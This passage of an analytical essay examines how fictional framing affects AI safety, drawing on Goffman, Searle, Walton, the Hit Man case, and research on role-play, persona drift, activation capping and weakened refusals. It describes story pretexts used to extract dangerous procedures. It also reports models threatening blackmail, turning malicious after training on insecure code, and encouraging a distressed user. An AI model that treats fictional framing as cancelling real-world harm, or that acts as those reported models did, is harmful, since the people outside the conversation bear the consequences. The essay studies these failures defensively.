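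Creane describes larps designed to produce bleed, including one about intimacy to which players bring their own questions and experiences. She also warns that such a game can lead to an identity crisis its designer did not foresee. Play also involves the body, whatever the fictional frame, so a knot between the shoulder blades from an evening's play will still be there the next morning.

The role-players' agreement not to judge a player by the character also gives players permission to act in ways they otherwise wouldn't, which larpers often call an *alibi*. A shy person can give orders as a queen, and someone who never raises his voice can try shouting. Creane writes that acting as a character can feel like a break from being oneself and lets players justify living by a different social contract. But she points out that the player's mind still does the character's thinking.

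This is why people can abuse the alibi. Suppose a player resents a colleague in the same game and has his character humiliate the colleague's character week after week. To everyone else, this looks like good villainy. The player knows he is taking revenge and relies on the others to keep treating it as play. The game began as a keying and still is one for the colleague, but the resentful player has turned part of it into a fabrication.

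### Fiction as a pretext

A request to a chat model can change in the same way. The crime novelist who asks for the locksmith's speech is keying a burglary, and she truthfully tells the model that it's for a story. Someone else may send the identical request because he means to break into a house that night. He wants instructions and presents them as dialogue, so his request is a fabrication that deceives the model, just as the locksmith was deceived into thinking he was in a film.

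Goffman's definition of fabrication mentions false belief, and one may doubt that a language model believes anything. But the comparison only requires that the model give a reply suited to one situation when it is really in another. The model may still have noticed the danger in the request, which fits better with what Chowdhury and colleagues found, because the burglar misrepresented the purpose rather than the danger. The term "fabrication" describes who knows what, but doesn't explain why the model goes along with it.

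Research on human fraud victims shows that they often help to keep a fabrication going. Burgard and Schlembach interviewed 30 victims of internet fraud in Austria and describe fraud as more like angling than robbery, because the victim has to take the bait. An attractive offer first lowers the victim's caution. The fraudster then has to keep the victim interested, and may ask for further payments, such as a vaccination fee for a pet supposedly waiting at the Hungarian border. Victims tend to explain away the warning signs, for example by telling themselves that the seller must be on holiday. They give up the story only when it becomes too implausible, often with a good deal of shame. A model keeping a long story consistent might also explain away warning signs, but confirming this would require evidence from models.

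One large difference from ordinary fraud is who bears the loss. The Austrian victims lost their own money, but when a model gives a burglar instructions, the loss falls on the homeowner, not the model. The homeowner is not in the conversation and has no chance to become suspicious.

A model can't use the distinction between keying and fabrication to work out which of the two it is facing. A novelist and a burglar can type the same words, so "this is for a story" is weak evidence about who is typing. The distinction is still useful because it shows that the burglar can't appeal to an agreement about fiction that he only pretended to enter.

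Models also meet the reverse case, in which someone presents pretence as real. Anthropic's tests with imaginary users resemble psychology experiments, and Goffman would presumably have called them benign fabrications. An agent working on a building's electronic locks could be in any of these situations. If the control system is a replica and everyone knows it, the security test is a keying. If a client lies about the replica, it is a fabrication. If an engineer at the security firm has typed in the wrong address, nobody has deceived anyone, and the mistake is like that of the neighbour who took a filmed burglary for a real one and called the police. The neighbour wasted an hour of police time, but the agent is about to unlock a real building that the engineer thinks is a replica.

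## What a fiction suspends and what stays in force

Suppose the novelist really is writing a novel, and the chat model has correctly understood that the locksmith is a character in it. Readers of the book can't accuse her of burglary, or of lying about a break-in that never took place. But if the locksmith describes his method accurately, any of them could use it on a neighbour's door. The fiction cancels some of the usual consequences of her words but not others, and the philosophy of fiction helps explain which ones it cancels.

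### Pretending to assert

The philosopher Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a *New York Times* report on a property tax dispute with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young officer potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary sense, but the reporter is making assertions, which have rules. She commits herself to the truth of what she writes and to believing it. She must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and it should not already be obvious to her and her readers. If she breaks a rule, readers can complain that she was wrong, careless or lying. They can't make these complaints about Murdoch if the officer never existed.

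Searle concluded that Murdoch *pretends* to make assertions, without meaning to deceive anyone, as a person might pretend to be Richard Nixon in a game of charades. (Pretending to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service would be deceptive.) He rejected the view that she is doing something else with her sentences, telling a story, because what a sentence does generally depends on what it means. If sentences did a wholly different job in novels, they would need different meanings there, and readers would have to relearn the language to follow one. Authors and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion and leave the meanings of the words unchanged.

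People pretend to do one thing by really doing a simpler one. Someone who pretends to hit a friend really swings an arm, and a child who pretends to drive a parked car really turns the wheel. In the same way, Murdoch pretends to assert things by really writing sentences.

Searle's account has consequences for dangerous information, though he was not writing about it. Because words keep their meanings in fiction, a reader can understand a procedure in the locksmith's dialogue as easily as one in a handbook. The real action involved in a pretence also has its normal effects. A person who pretends to hit a friend by swinging an arm from a step away will really hit the friend if the friend leans forward.

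Searle also held that whether a text is fiction depends on its author's intentions, not on any feature of the text. A novelist and a burglar can therefore send a chat model identical requests.

Not everything in a novel is fictional. When Conan Doyle mentions Baker Street and Paddington Station, he refers to real places. Searle determines what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake if Dr Watson never lived, but he did if he sent Holmes to Paddington by an impossible route. Some sentences in novels are plain assertions, such as Tolstoy's remark about happy families at the start of *Anna Karenina*. A whole story can also convey a serious message that none of its sentences states.

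For a procedure in a story, the test is whether the person who requested it would count it as a mistake if the procedure didn't work. A novelist may want the scene to sound right, but her chapter doesn't suffer if the locksmith's tool would jam in a real lock. If the person insists that every step must work, that part of the reply is serious information, whichever character says it. This doesn't reveal why the person wants it, since some novelists also want every detail to be accurate.

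When a character in a story explains a procedure, such as how to pick a lock, the author doesn't vouch for it, so a reader has less reason to trust it than if it came from a manual. But a reader can test a lock-picking method on one lock in an afternoon, and if it works, it no longer matters that the author didn't vouch for it.

### Tree stumps and teacups

*The force of fictional discourse* (Bergman and Franzén, 2022) calls one rival to Searle's theory the make-believe view. On that view, an author really prescribes that her readers imagine certain things, rather than merely pretending to assert.

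Kendall Walton gave the best-known account of make-believe in his book *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). Hancock's review, also titled *Mimesis as Make-believe*, opens with a passage in which Walton says that anyone who wants to understand novels and paintings should look first at dolls and toy trucks. A doll is a *prop*. Walton's *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism* (2013) defines props as real objects or states of affairs that make things true in the make-believe world.

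Semeijn (2023) explains the idea with an example of two boys, Gregory and Eric, who decide that the tree stumps in a garden are bears. Their decision is a *principle of generation*, a rule that turns facts about props into facts of the game. Wherever there is a stump, the players are to imagine a bear. A stump hidden in the bushes is therefore a bear in the game, even if neither boy knows it is there.

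A stump is still a stump when children pretend it is a bear, and a boy who trips over it will bruise his shin on wood. Similarly, the text of a story about a burglary is what Walton calls a prop, which readers use to imagine the burglary. The text is also real writing, and someone can copy its contents and use them for another purpose.

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler describes how players keep the imagined and the real apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her account with an experiment by Alan Leslie in which children hold a tea party with empty cups. When an adult tips one cup over, the children treat it as empty and the other as full. Gendler calls this *mirroring*, because events in the game follow the pattern of real ones. She uses *quarantining* to mean that players treat pretended events as having effects only inside the game and don't act on pretended beliefs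 outside it. In the experiment, no child expects the table to be wet.

Players quarantine their beliefs and attitudes, but this doesn't change what is in the cup. The table stays dry because the cup is empty. If a parent had filled it without the children realizing, the same movement in the same game would have soaked the tablecloth, even though the children understood what kind of game they were playing.

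Even in the mind, what people imagine is not fully quarantined from how they perceive and act. Gendler calls this *contagion*, and argues in *Imaginative contagion* that it is more common than people have recognised. Someone who imagines a tiger in the kitchen may hesitate at the kitchen door. Someone who has just imagined a sheep may mistake a rock for a ram. To explain this, Gendler proposes a state she calls *alief*, an automatic tendency to react to how something appears, whatever one believes about it. For example, a person can know that a bedpan is sterile and still not want to drink from it.

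Philosophers disagree about how far immersion goes. According to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susanna Schellenberg argues that an actor deep in a role can reach a state partway between imagining and believing, while Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that borderline cases are a poor reason to treat imagining and believing as one state. Both positions are compatible with the bleed that role-players describe.

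Readers also pick up ordinary factual beliefs from fiction. *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011) reviews experiments in which people read stories containing false statements, for example that most forms of mental illness are contagious, and were then more inclined to believe those statements about the real world. In other research, a narrative influenced readers as much when it was labelled a television drama script as when it was labelled a news transcript. One explanation is that people accept what they read by default and rarely make the extra effort to reject it while enjoying a story. The effect has limits, since readers of fantasy novels don't come to believe in dragons. The experiments used realistic stories, which are the kind the crime novelist wants to write.

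### Meaning and consequence

A frame changes what an act means to the people who share the frame. An insult between two actors means something different from an insult between two strangers, because the actors know they are performing in a play. But a frame doesn't change what a reader learns from a text, what a command does to a computer, or what happens to people who never joined, because these effects don't depend on a shared understanding.

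One can examine an act inside a fiction by asking whether each of its effects depends on someone's understanding of what is going on. A threat frightens because its hearer believes the speaker may carry it out, so knowing that it is part of a game removes most of the fear. But a lock opens when its pins are in the right place, whatever the person picking it thinks he is doing.

The table applies this to four cases. In the first, a player speaking as a villain threatens another willing player. In the second, a character recites a procedure that actually works. In the third, a player sends a cruel message to a real person outside the game and explains that it was "in character". In the fourth, an agent issues a *tool call*, a command that operates a program or a machine, because it believes its surroundings are a simulation.

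| Act | What the frame suspends | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A villain's threat to a fellow player | The claim that the speaker will carry it out, and the hearer's reason to seek help | Fear that leaks out of the game, and any threat the speaker really means |
| A working procedure spoken by a character | The author's guarantee that it is correct, and any advice to follow it | The steps themselves, which work for any reader who tries them |
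| A cruel message to an outsider "in character" | Nothing for the recipient, though other players may think no worse of the sender | The hurt, and the sender's responsibility for it |
| A tool call in a supposed simulation | The agent's and the operator's understanding of it as a real act | Whatever the command does to the system that receives it |

The fictional frame changes the threat most. Sent to someone who isn't a willing player, the same words become the cruel message. A chat model that plays a villain therefore has to keep checking whether its user is still a willing player. This matters much less for the procedure, which would work just as well for a delighted reader as for a frightened one.

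If the building's control system is a replica, the tool call is harmless because of the replica, not because of what the agent believes, just as the table stayed dry because the cup was empty. If the agent sincerely but wrongly believes it is in a simulation, people may blame it less, or blame the engineer who set up the test, but the doors will still be open.

Language models make this confusion easier because they produce everything as text, including threats, procedures and tool calls. Searle's conventions of fiction work on readers who know them, but a door controller carries out a valid command whether the text before it was a work order or a thriller.

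### The story that resembled a secret

In 1944, the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a futuristic super-bomb, while the United States was secretly building an atomic bomb. By 8 March, according to the article *Deadline (science fiction story)*, the army's Counterintelligence Corps had noticed how closely some of the story's technical details resembled the work at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller later remembered his colleagues there discussing the story in astonishment over lunch.

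Investigators questioned the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, and then Cartmill. Boing Boing's *Science fiction writers implicated in vast A-bomb conspiracy, 1944* (2008), which summarises a column by the writer Robert Silverberg, reports that Cartmill's home in Manhattan Beach, California, alarmed them because the bomb programme was called the Manhattan Project.

According to a 1984 study by Albert Berger, quoted by Lynceans, Cartmill explained that most of the technical material came from Campbell's letters and the rest from his own general knowledge. Campbell had collected the material in his letters from unclassified scientific journals. Other writers had been putting atomic weapons into stories since at least 1934. The website Flying Cars and Food Pills lists several such stories from 1940, including a serial in *Liberty* magazine about a Nazi takeover of America with atomic power.

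The investigators were right to ignore the label "fiction", because a German physicist could have learned a real secret from a fictional scientist as easily as from a captured report. They were wrong only about where the material came from. "Deadline" gave its readers little uplift, because anyone with a good library could find the same facts. If Campbell had got them from a friend at Los Alamos, the same story would have been a serious leak.

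Still, "it was all public" is a weaker defence than it sounds, because gathering public facts takes work. Campbell had searched the journals and brought scattered facts together, so his readers didn't have to. For a bomb that needed huge factories, this saved an enemy almost no work. But for something one person could make at home, gathering the facts might be most of the work, and a chat model can do it in seconds.

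The fanzine *Scientifictionist* (1946) reported that Campbell also persuaded the army that suppressing atomic stories in *Astounding* would tip off the enemy, because readers were used to such stories and would wonder why they had stopped. A chat model's refusal can also give something away, but this probably matters less because the model refuses so many harmless requests that any single refusal reveals little. The story's accuracy had worried the army, but after the war fans praised it. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Cartmill, Cleve*, they took enormous pride in the story and used it as a prime exhibit in arguments about whether science fiction predicts the future.

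### The murder manual

In March 1993, James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Lawrence Horn, Mildred's former husband and Trevor's father, had hired him. The year before, Perry had ordered the book *Hit Man* from its publisher, Paladin Press, and he followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

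Press reports say that *Hit Man* began as a crime novel, which its author rewrote as a manual at the publisher's suggestion. If so, the professional killer who narrates it was originally a fictional character, and the author at first wrote as him the way Conan Doyle wrote as Dr Watson. By the time Perry read it, the book was 130 pages of direct instruction.

A trial judge dismissed the families' case because he held that the American constitution's guarantee of free speech protected the book. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997). American law strongly protects people who argue in general terms that breaking the law is justified, and the trial judge had thought this covered a book that "merely teaches" how to commit a crime. The appeals judges distinguished abstract teaching about whether violence is right, which is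 protected, from teaching someone how to carry out a murder.

Paladin tried to frame *Hit Man* as essentially a comic book, so fantastical in its enthusiasm for murder that nobody could take it seriously. The judges called this "disturbingly disingenuous". The book's advertising and cover also carried disclaimers, including one saying it was for academic study only. The court held that a few such phrases could not alter what the rest of the text plainly taught, and thought that Paladin had added them to titillate buyers.

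The judges applied the same reasoning to their own judgment. They quoted the murder manual to show what kind of book it was, but left out parts of the passages to reduce the danger to the public. They could see that the instructions would work just as well inside a frame as serious as a judgment condemning the book.

The case only partly supports the distinction between meaning and consequence, because it depended so much on intention. For the purposes of that stage of the case, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. The families conceded that Paladin also hoped to sell it to novelists, police officers, criminologists and people who read about crime for fun. Paladin sold about 13,000 copies, presumably most of them to people who never hurt anyone. The court decided that free speech gave Paladin no automatic defence and sent the case back for trial, without finding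 the publisher liable.

Broadcasters and newspapers had warned that such a ruling would expose any publisher whose audience copied a crime to liability. The judges answered that a film or novel nearly always has an obvious lawful purpose, and that the context normally rules out an intention to help criminals. Fictional framing therefore matters for blame. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, an edited version of the judgment for students, Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) ask whether detailed instructions in a dramatic narrative would have changed the analysis. Under the court's reasoning they probably would have, because a thriller writer could point to readers who wanted a thriller.

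But Perry could have learned the same things from the thriller if its author had kept the steps intact. A court decides whether someone is liable for harm that has already happened, so it considers what the publisher intended. A developer deciding what a model may write is trying to prevent harm, and an innocent purpose doesn't help if the text is just as useful to a murderer. Developers therefore have a reason to make their written rules stricter than the law about working procedures in fiction, but not about murder as a subject, which a novelist can explore in as much depth as she likes without including any usable steps.

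The case never went to trial. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, and in 1999 the publisher's insurer paid millions of dollars to settle. Paladin said in Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999) that it had no say in the decision and was extremely disappointed. It withdrew the book and, according to *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, an article from the publishers' association IBPA, warned of damage to free speech.

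### Harm in the depiction itself

The lasting harms discussed so far come mostly from the information a text contains, but this arguably leaves out a great deal. Many people would object strongly to a sexual story about a real colleague, or to a comic tale that presents a massacre as good fun, even though neither teaches anyone anything.

The story about the colleague fits the distinction fairly easily. She never agreed to be in it, and if it circulates at work, people will look at her differently and she will know it. The author and his friends may all understand that it's only a story, but she is in the same position as the outsider who received the cruel message.

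The massacre is a harder case because fiction can convey serious messages, as Searle noted, and a story can be a good way to spread a vile one. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Liao and Gendler describe a study in which people who encountered armed robbery in a video game came to think that real armed robbery was more likely, but did not change their minds about assault, rape or murder. Readers also resist some moral claims in fiction, which philosophers call *imaginative resistance*. A standard example is a version of *Macbeth* in which the murder of Duncan is unfortunate only because it spoils Macbeth's sleep. Most readers will accept ghosts and witches in a story, but find it hard to accept that moral claim. Their reluctance offers some protection against a story that endorses cruelty, though presumably less for readers who already half agree with it.

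The context around a depiction can also change its effect. Liao and Gendler report that films which showed smoking favorably made young people more inclined to smoke, and that an anti-smoking message before the film cancelled the effect. No message before *Hit Man* could have stopped its instructions from working. A depiction does harm largely through what people take it to mean, so framing can increase or reduce that harm, as when a novelist describes a massacre in a way that makes readers hate massacres.

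Context therefore matters much more when a chat model is asked for something cruel or frightening than when it is asked for a procedure that works. A model that judges both kinds of request by how dark they sound will refuse a war novel, and may allow a cheerful story in which a kindly chemist explains each step of a working procedure.

Some objections to a depiction don't depend on its effects. Most people think it wrong to write a sexual story about a child, even if the child is invented and nobody else ever reads it. They may also fear what such a story encourages, but few would change their minds if a study found that it encouraged nothing. The distinction between meaning and consequence can't account for this judgement, because it only separates effects that a fictional frame can cancel from those that it can't. A developer who forbids such stories needs a separate moral reason, and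 the judgement that writing them is wrong in itself provides one.

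## How a language model takes on a role

When a person plays a thief, the player is distinct from the character. Fine's player knows about the dice and can put them down, and Searle's novelist only pretends to assert what her narrator tells the reader. When a chat model speaks the locksmith's lines, it is less clear who, if anyone, is playing him. On one influential view, even the helpful assistant, which seems the natural candidate because the user was talking to it a moment earlier, is a character.

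### Role-play all the way down

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) begins with a *base model*, which has had no post-training and can only continue a text. A developer can make it hold a conversation by placing a hidden passage before the user's first message. The passage introduces a friendly, knowledgeable assistant and gives some sample dialogue, laid out like a script. The model continues the script, and the most likely next line is what such an assistant would say. If the passage introduced a pirate, the model would play a pirate in the same way.

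The conversation soon grows much longer than the hidden passage that describes the model's role, and all of it is part of the script. A user can therefore change the role, deliberately or not, without editing that passage. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why the chat model in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened blackmail and declared love in February 2023. Novels and films contain many rejected lovers and many computers that turn against people. Once a conversation starts to read like one of those stories, the model is likely to continue it as one of those characters.

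Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor, because an actor has usually read the play. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model that agrees to think of an object doesn't pick one at the start, unless it writes the choice down somewhere. Instead, it gives answers that are consistent with each other. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the answers. Its character is unsettled in the same way. At any point, many characters could have said everything so far, and each new line rules some of them out. When the novelist first asks for a locksmith, he could be a man who boasts about his trade or a man who teaches it, and her next few messages will help decide which.

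Shanahan and colleagues credit this picture to *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name janus. In its terms, the model is a simulator and the characters are *simulacra*. A simulacrum can act as if it had beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own. On this view, a chat model has no true self and is "role-play all the way down", so a user who gets it to behave badly has not uncovered one. The model therefore lacks the lowest of Fine's levels, the person. When it breaks character, it goes back to playing the assistant, whereas a player at a gaming table goes back to being a person.

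Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and say it is unclear how post-training affects it. They also warn against finding the account reassuring, because what a model does in character has real consequences if it can send emails or use a bank account. A user whom it tricks into sending money will not care that it was playing a part.

### The assistant as a character

The view needed an update because almost everyone who uses a chat model uses one that has had post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during its first training, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They don't claim that the basic idea is original. If they are right, one can predict much of what a chat model does by asking what sort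 of character the Assistant is.

Their evidence includes some odd results from fine-tuning. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly puts flaws in a program is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The model doesn't become malicious if the training requests openly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act. The comparison suggests that models can learn different things from the same behaviour depending on whether it is in earnest or in a keying.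 These results concern training, though, and a model that learned from the difference might still lose track of it in the middle of a story.

On the persona view, declining to help burglars may be a trait of the Assistant, like its politeness, so a model playing someone else may not have it. Marks and colleagues describe behaviour that counts against the simplest version of this idea. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it wasn't speaking as the Assistant. It made the coin land on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Over many variants of the experiment, the base model typically gave each outcome about the same chance. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a document that began as instructions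 for making a biological weapon, it also changed the subject every time.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or post-training may have added something like a content filter that applies whichever character is speaking. On either explanation, a villain played by the model will still refuse some requests. However, the examples involve mass killing, and refusals of lesser crimes may well depend more on the character.

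They are also unsure whether the Assistant is the only thing that matters. They discuss the possibility that the model simulates a whole story with the Assistant in it, and that the story has a direction of its own. In *Breaking Bad*, a mild chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord. A model continuing a story like that could gradually turn a helpful assistant into a harmful one, even if no character had planned it.

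### Measuring drift from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied where the Assistant sits among the other characters a model can play. They had three open models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role to a fixed set of questions. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations over only the answers in which it took on the part. This gave each role a point in a space, with roles that the model represented in similar ways close together.

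The roles varied most along much the same line in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and sea monsters were at the other. The model's default persona was very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the *Assistant axis* as the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here the first term is the average of the activations when the model answers as itself, and the second is the average over all the roles it fully played. The position of any reply along *v* measures how Assistant-like the model is at that moment. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models in this direction, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant partly out of people already in the training text.

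To measure drift, the researchers had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests to write in a particular voice could also move them. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. A model may therefore stay far from the Assistant mainly because the user keeps sending the kind of message that moved it there.

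Drift matters because it is correlated with harmful answers. Lu and colleagues set up 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model took a role and answered an innocent question, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the model had moved from the Assistant in the opening exchange, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models that had stayed near the Assistant rarely gave one. The role itself also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

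Their remedy, *activation capping*, sets a minimum position along the axis and corrects the model whenever it falls below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

In this formula, *h* stands for the activations at one layer of the network, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is their position along the axis (with *v* scaled to length 1), and *τ* is the minimum. If the position is above *τ*, the second factor is zero and the activations stay the same. If the position is below *τ*, the formula adds enough of *v* to bring it up to *τ*.

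Lu and colleagues tested capping on two of the models with requests that used a persona to get harmful answers. Across the three models, such personas had raised the rate of harmful answers from under 5% to between 65% and 89%. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also helped in a conversation with no attempt to trick the model, in which Llama 3.3 had gradually begun to encourage a distressed simulated user who wanted to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, the model's replies acknowledged the distress and suggested turning to other people.

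None of those tests measured how well the model writes fiction. The minimum was roughly the average position of the model's ordinary Assistant replies, so capping might make the novelist's locksmith sound like the Assistant. It may still allow some role-play. In one conversation, a capped model played a crooked information broker, but it steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. The experiments also left out reasoning models and the strongest commercial models, which may stay in the Assistant role more consistently.

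### Characters who know too much

When a player at a gaming table overhears a plot that her character hasn't heard, she must play the character as unaware of it. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models can do the same. In one scene, the model plays a bystander while two mechanics mention in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The scene description includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the bystander knows, which doesn't include Spanish. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the bystander shouldn't know, but Gemma-4-31B had him answer that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

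Because a model might hit on the right answer by guessing, Zhang gave each of the 480 scenes a twin that was identical except for the hidden object and place. The score for a reply is

$$D = I(\text{own fact}) - I(\text{twin's fact})$$

where *I* is 1 if the reply names at least part of the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A blind guess is as likely to match the twin as the real scene, so guesses cancel out on average. A score of 100 percentage points means that every character gave away the secret.

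Eleven open models averaged 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Misunderstanding the scene was not the main reason the models leaked this speech. When Zhang asked them out of character whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the eleven answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and they leaked just as much in the scenes they had got right. One character denied understanding the speech and then revealed its topic in the same reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

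Zhang then compared role-play with two other ways of writing the scene, asking only what was said. In role-play, characters scored 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech. When the model wrote the character's line as the scene's author, it scored 76 and 81. An all-knowing narrator scored 95 and 97. The characters were thus much closer to the narrator than to people who don't know the language or can't hear the speech. Zhang suggests that the models learned this from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things that the characters missed.

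Better models can keep what they know separate from what their character could perceive. Five of the six proprietary models had leaks of 9 points or less in the main tests, and the sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 26 points to 3 on foreign speech when it reasoned for longer. But a model that did well in one format could still fail in another. In a separate test with unheard speech, changing only the layout of the scene's data raised Gemma-4-31B's leak from 0 to 62 points, and a combination of changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0 to 21. The reliable fix was to give the model only what its character could perceive, which reduced the average leak in the open models to zero.

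None of these scenes was dangerous, and revealing a secret is different from helping a burglar. Still, a model that can state a boundary correctly and then cross it in its writing might do the same with the boundary between a story and a usable procedure. The novelist also can't rely on a character's ignorance to keep her chapter harmless. Even if she makes the thief a clumsy apprentice who has never opened a lock, the model may give him everything it has learned about locks.

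### Can a model have a player's attitude?

Human players separate the levels of a game partly by knowledge and partly by their attitude towards the game, which Suits described as accepting its rules just because they make the activity possible. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of play in agents that had no task. They left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 for thirty hours, each on its own copy of a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring.

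The agents built towers, went bowling with the rock, and drew pictures with the cubes. Cloos and colleagues identified four signs of play: the agents made up rules, returned to activities with variations, engaged in make-believe, and pursued goals for their own sake. One agent laid out the cubes as a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in the hour hand's position. Later, the same agent celebrated fifty cycles of juggling, then worked out that the catches had been too quick to be real, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. This is the best evidence of something like Suits's attitude, since nobody else was there to object.

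A sceptic can explain all of this without attributing any attitude to the model. The agents were described in a file as naturally curious and easily bored, and whenever one stopped, it received an automatic message to carry on doing whatever it wanted. On Shanahan and colleagues' account, the model only has to continue the story of a curious creature on an island, and a scrupulous juggler is a plausible character in such a story. Another Claude model scored the agents' behaviour for play. Agents running GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did a much narrower range of things, so the behaviour may depend a good deal on the character that Anthropic trained.

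Five more Claude agents ran without the file and with much shorter instructions, and the range of their activities showed no clear difference, which suggests that the file explains little of that range. The agents also learned from what they did. In a later test, those with thirty hours' experience got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point in an hour, against 3.5 for newcomers. But learning a skill doesn't require a playful attitude, and Cloos and colleagues claim only that the behaviour looks like play. They leave open whether the agents experience anything.

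Whether a model respects the game's boundary matters more for refusals than whether it has the attitude. The island was a poor test of this because it had nobody the agents could hurt. In early runs, some agents read the program that defined their world, and some came across other agents' runs and began to interact with them, so Cloos and colleagues put each agent in a sandbox. Security software therefore enforced the game's boundary, which the agents had not agreed to.

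### Three explanations of weakened refusal

A chat model might refuse to explain how to open a particular lock, then explain it when the thief in a story is speaking. It may be treating the harm as pretend, since one character is telling another how to break into a house that doesn't exist and there seems to be no victim. That would be a mistake, because although the story changes what the words mean, a reader can still use them to open the lock.

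Or the model may register the harm but give more weight to staying in character. This is a special case of *competing objectives*, the first of two reasons Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 for why safety training fails. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises it as a conflict between being helpful and being safe, in which some requests appeal so strongly to helpfulness that the model puts it ahead of safety. In role-play, being helpful includes *role fidelity*, or how closely the replies fit the character, so a model playing a thief would be less helpful in this sense if it suddenly recited a safety policy.

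Wei and colleagues called their other reason *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns language and reasoning from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it can follow a request in forms that its refusal training never covered. Perhaps that training included too few examples of thieves in stories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem without fiction, in which people sometimes get past safeguards by using a language that is rare in the training data. There is also evidence that safe behaviour is especially hard to extend to new tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in simulated drone flights and office work. The models imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's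 behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new ones.

The explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if one changed the request:

| Change | The model takes the harm to be pretend | Staying in character outweighs refusing | Refusal training covered stories too thinly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user mentions that someone will try the steps on a real door | Refusal returns | Little change, if the thief would still answer | Refusal returns only if the request now resembles the training examples |
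| An honest locksmith replaces the thief | No change, because both are invented | Refusal returns, perhaps in the locksmith's own words | Little change, if both kinds of story were rare in training |
| The request has an unusual form but no story or character | Refusal holds | Refusal holds | Refusal weakens |

Lu and colleagues' angel and demon roles are relevant to the honest locksmith example. Both characters are invented, so a model that simply treated fiction as harmless should have answered equally badly as either. It answered worse as the demon, which fits role fidelity better. The persona view suggests a slightly different mechanism, in which the role and the refusal may not compete if the model is no longer speaking as the character who would have refused.

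Thin training coverage must be part of the explanation, since rare languages also weaken refusals and involve no pretence or character. But it doesn't easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the document about a biological weapon, because post-training consists almost entirely of conversations and the document wasn't one. Refusal can evidently extend far beyond its training examples when the harm is extreme enough.

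The idea that the model takes the harm to be pretend is the hardest to test from outside. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a model's internal states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones during role-play, which counts against a crude version of the idea, that the story hides the danger altogether. But an actor who knows that poison is dangerous may still pour it on stage, believing that the bottle holds water. A model might likewise register that a subject is dangerous and still treat its answer as having no effect outside the story.

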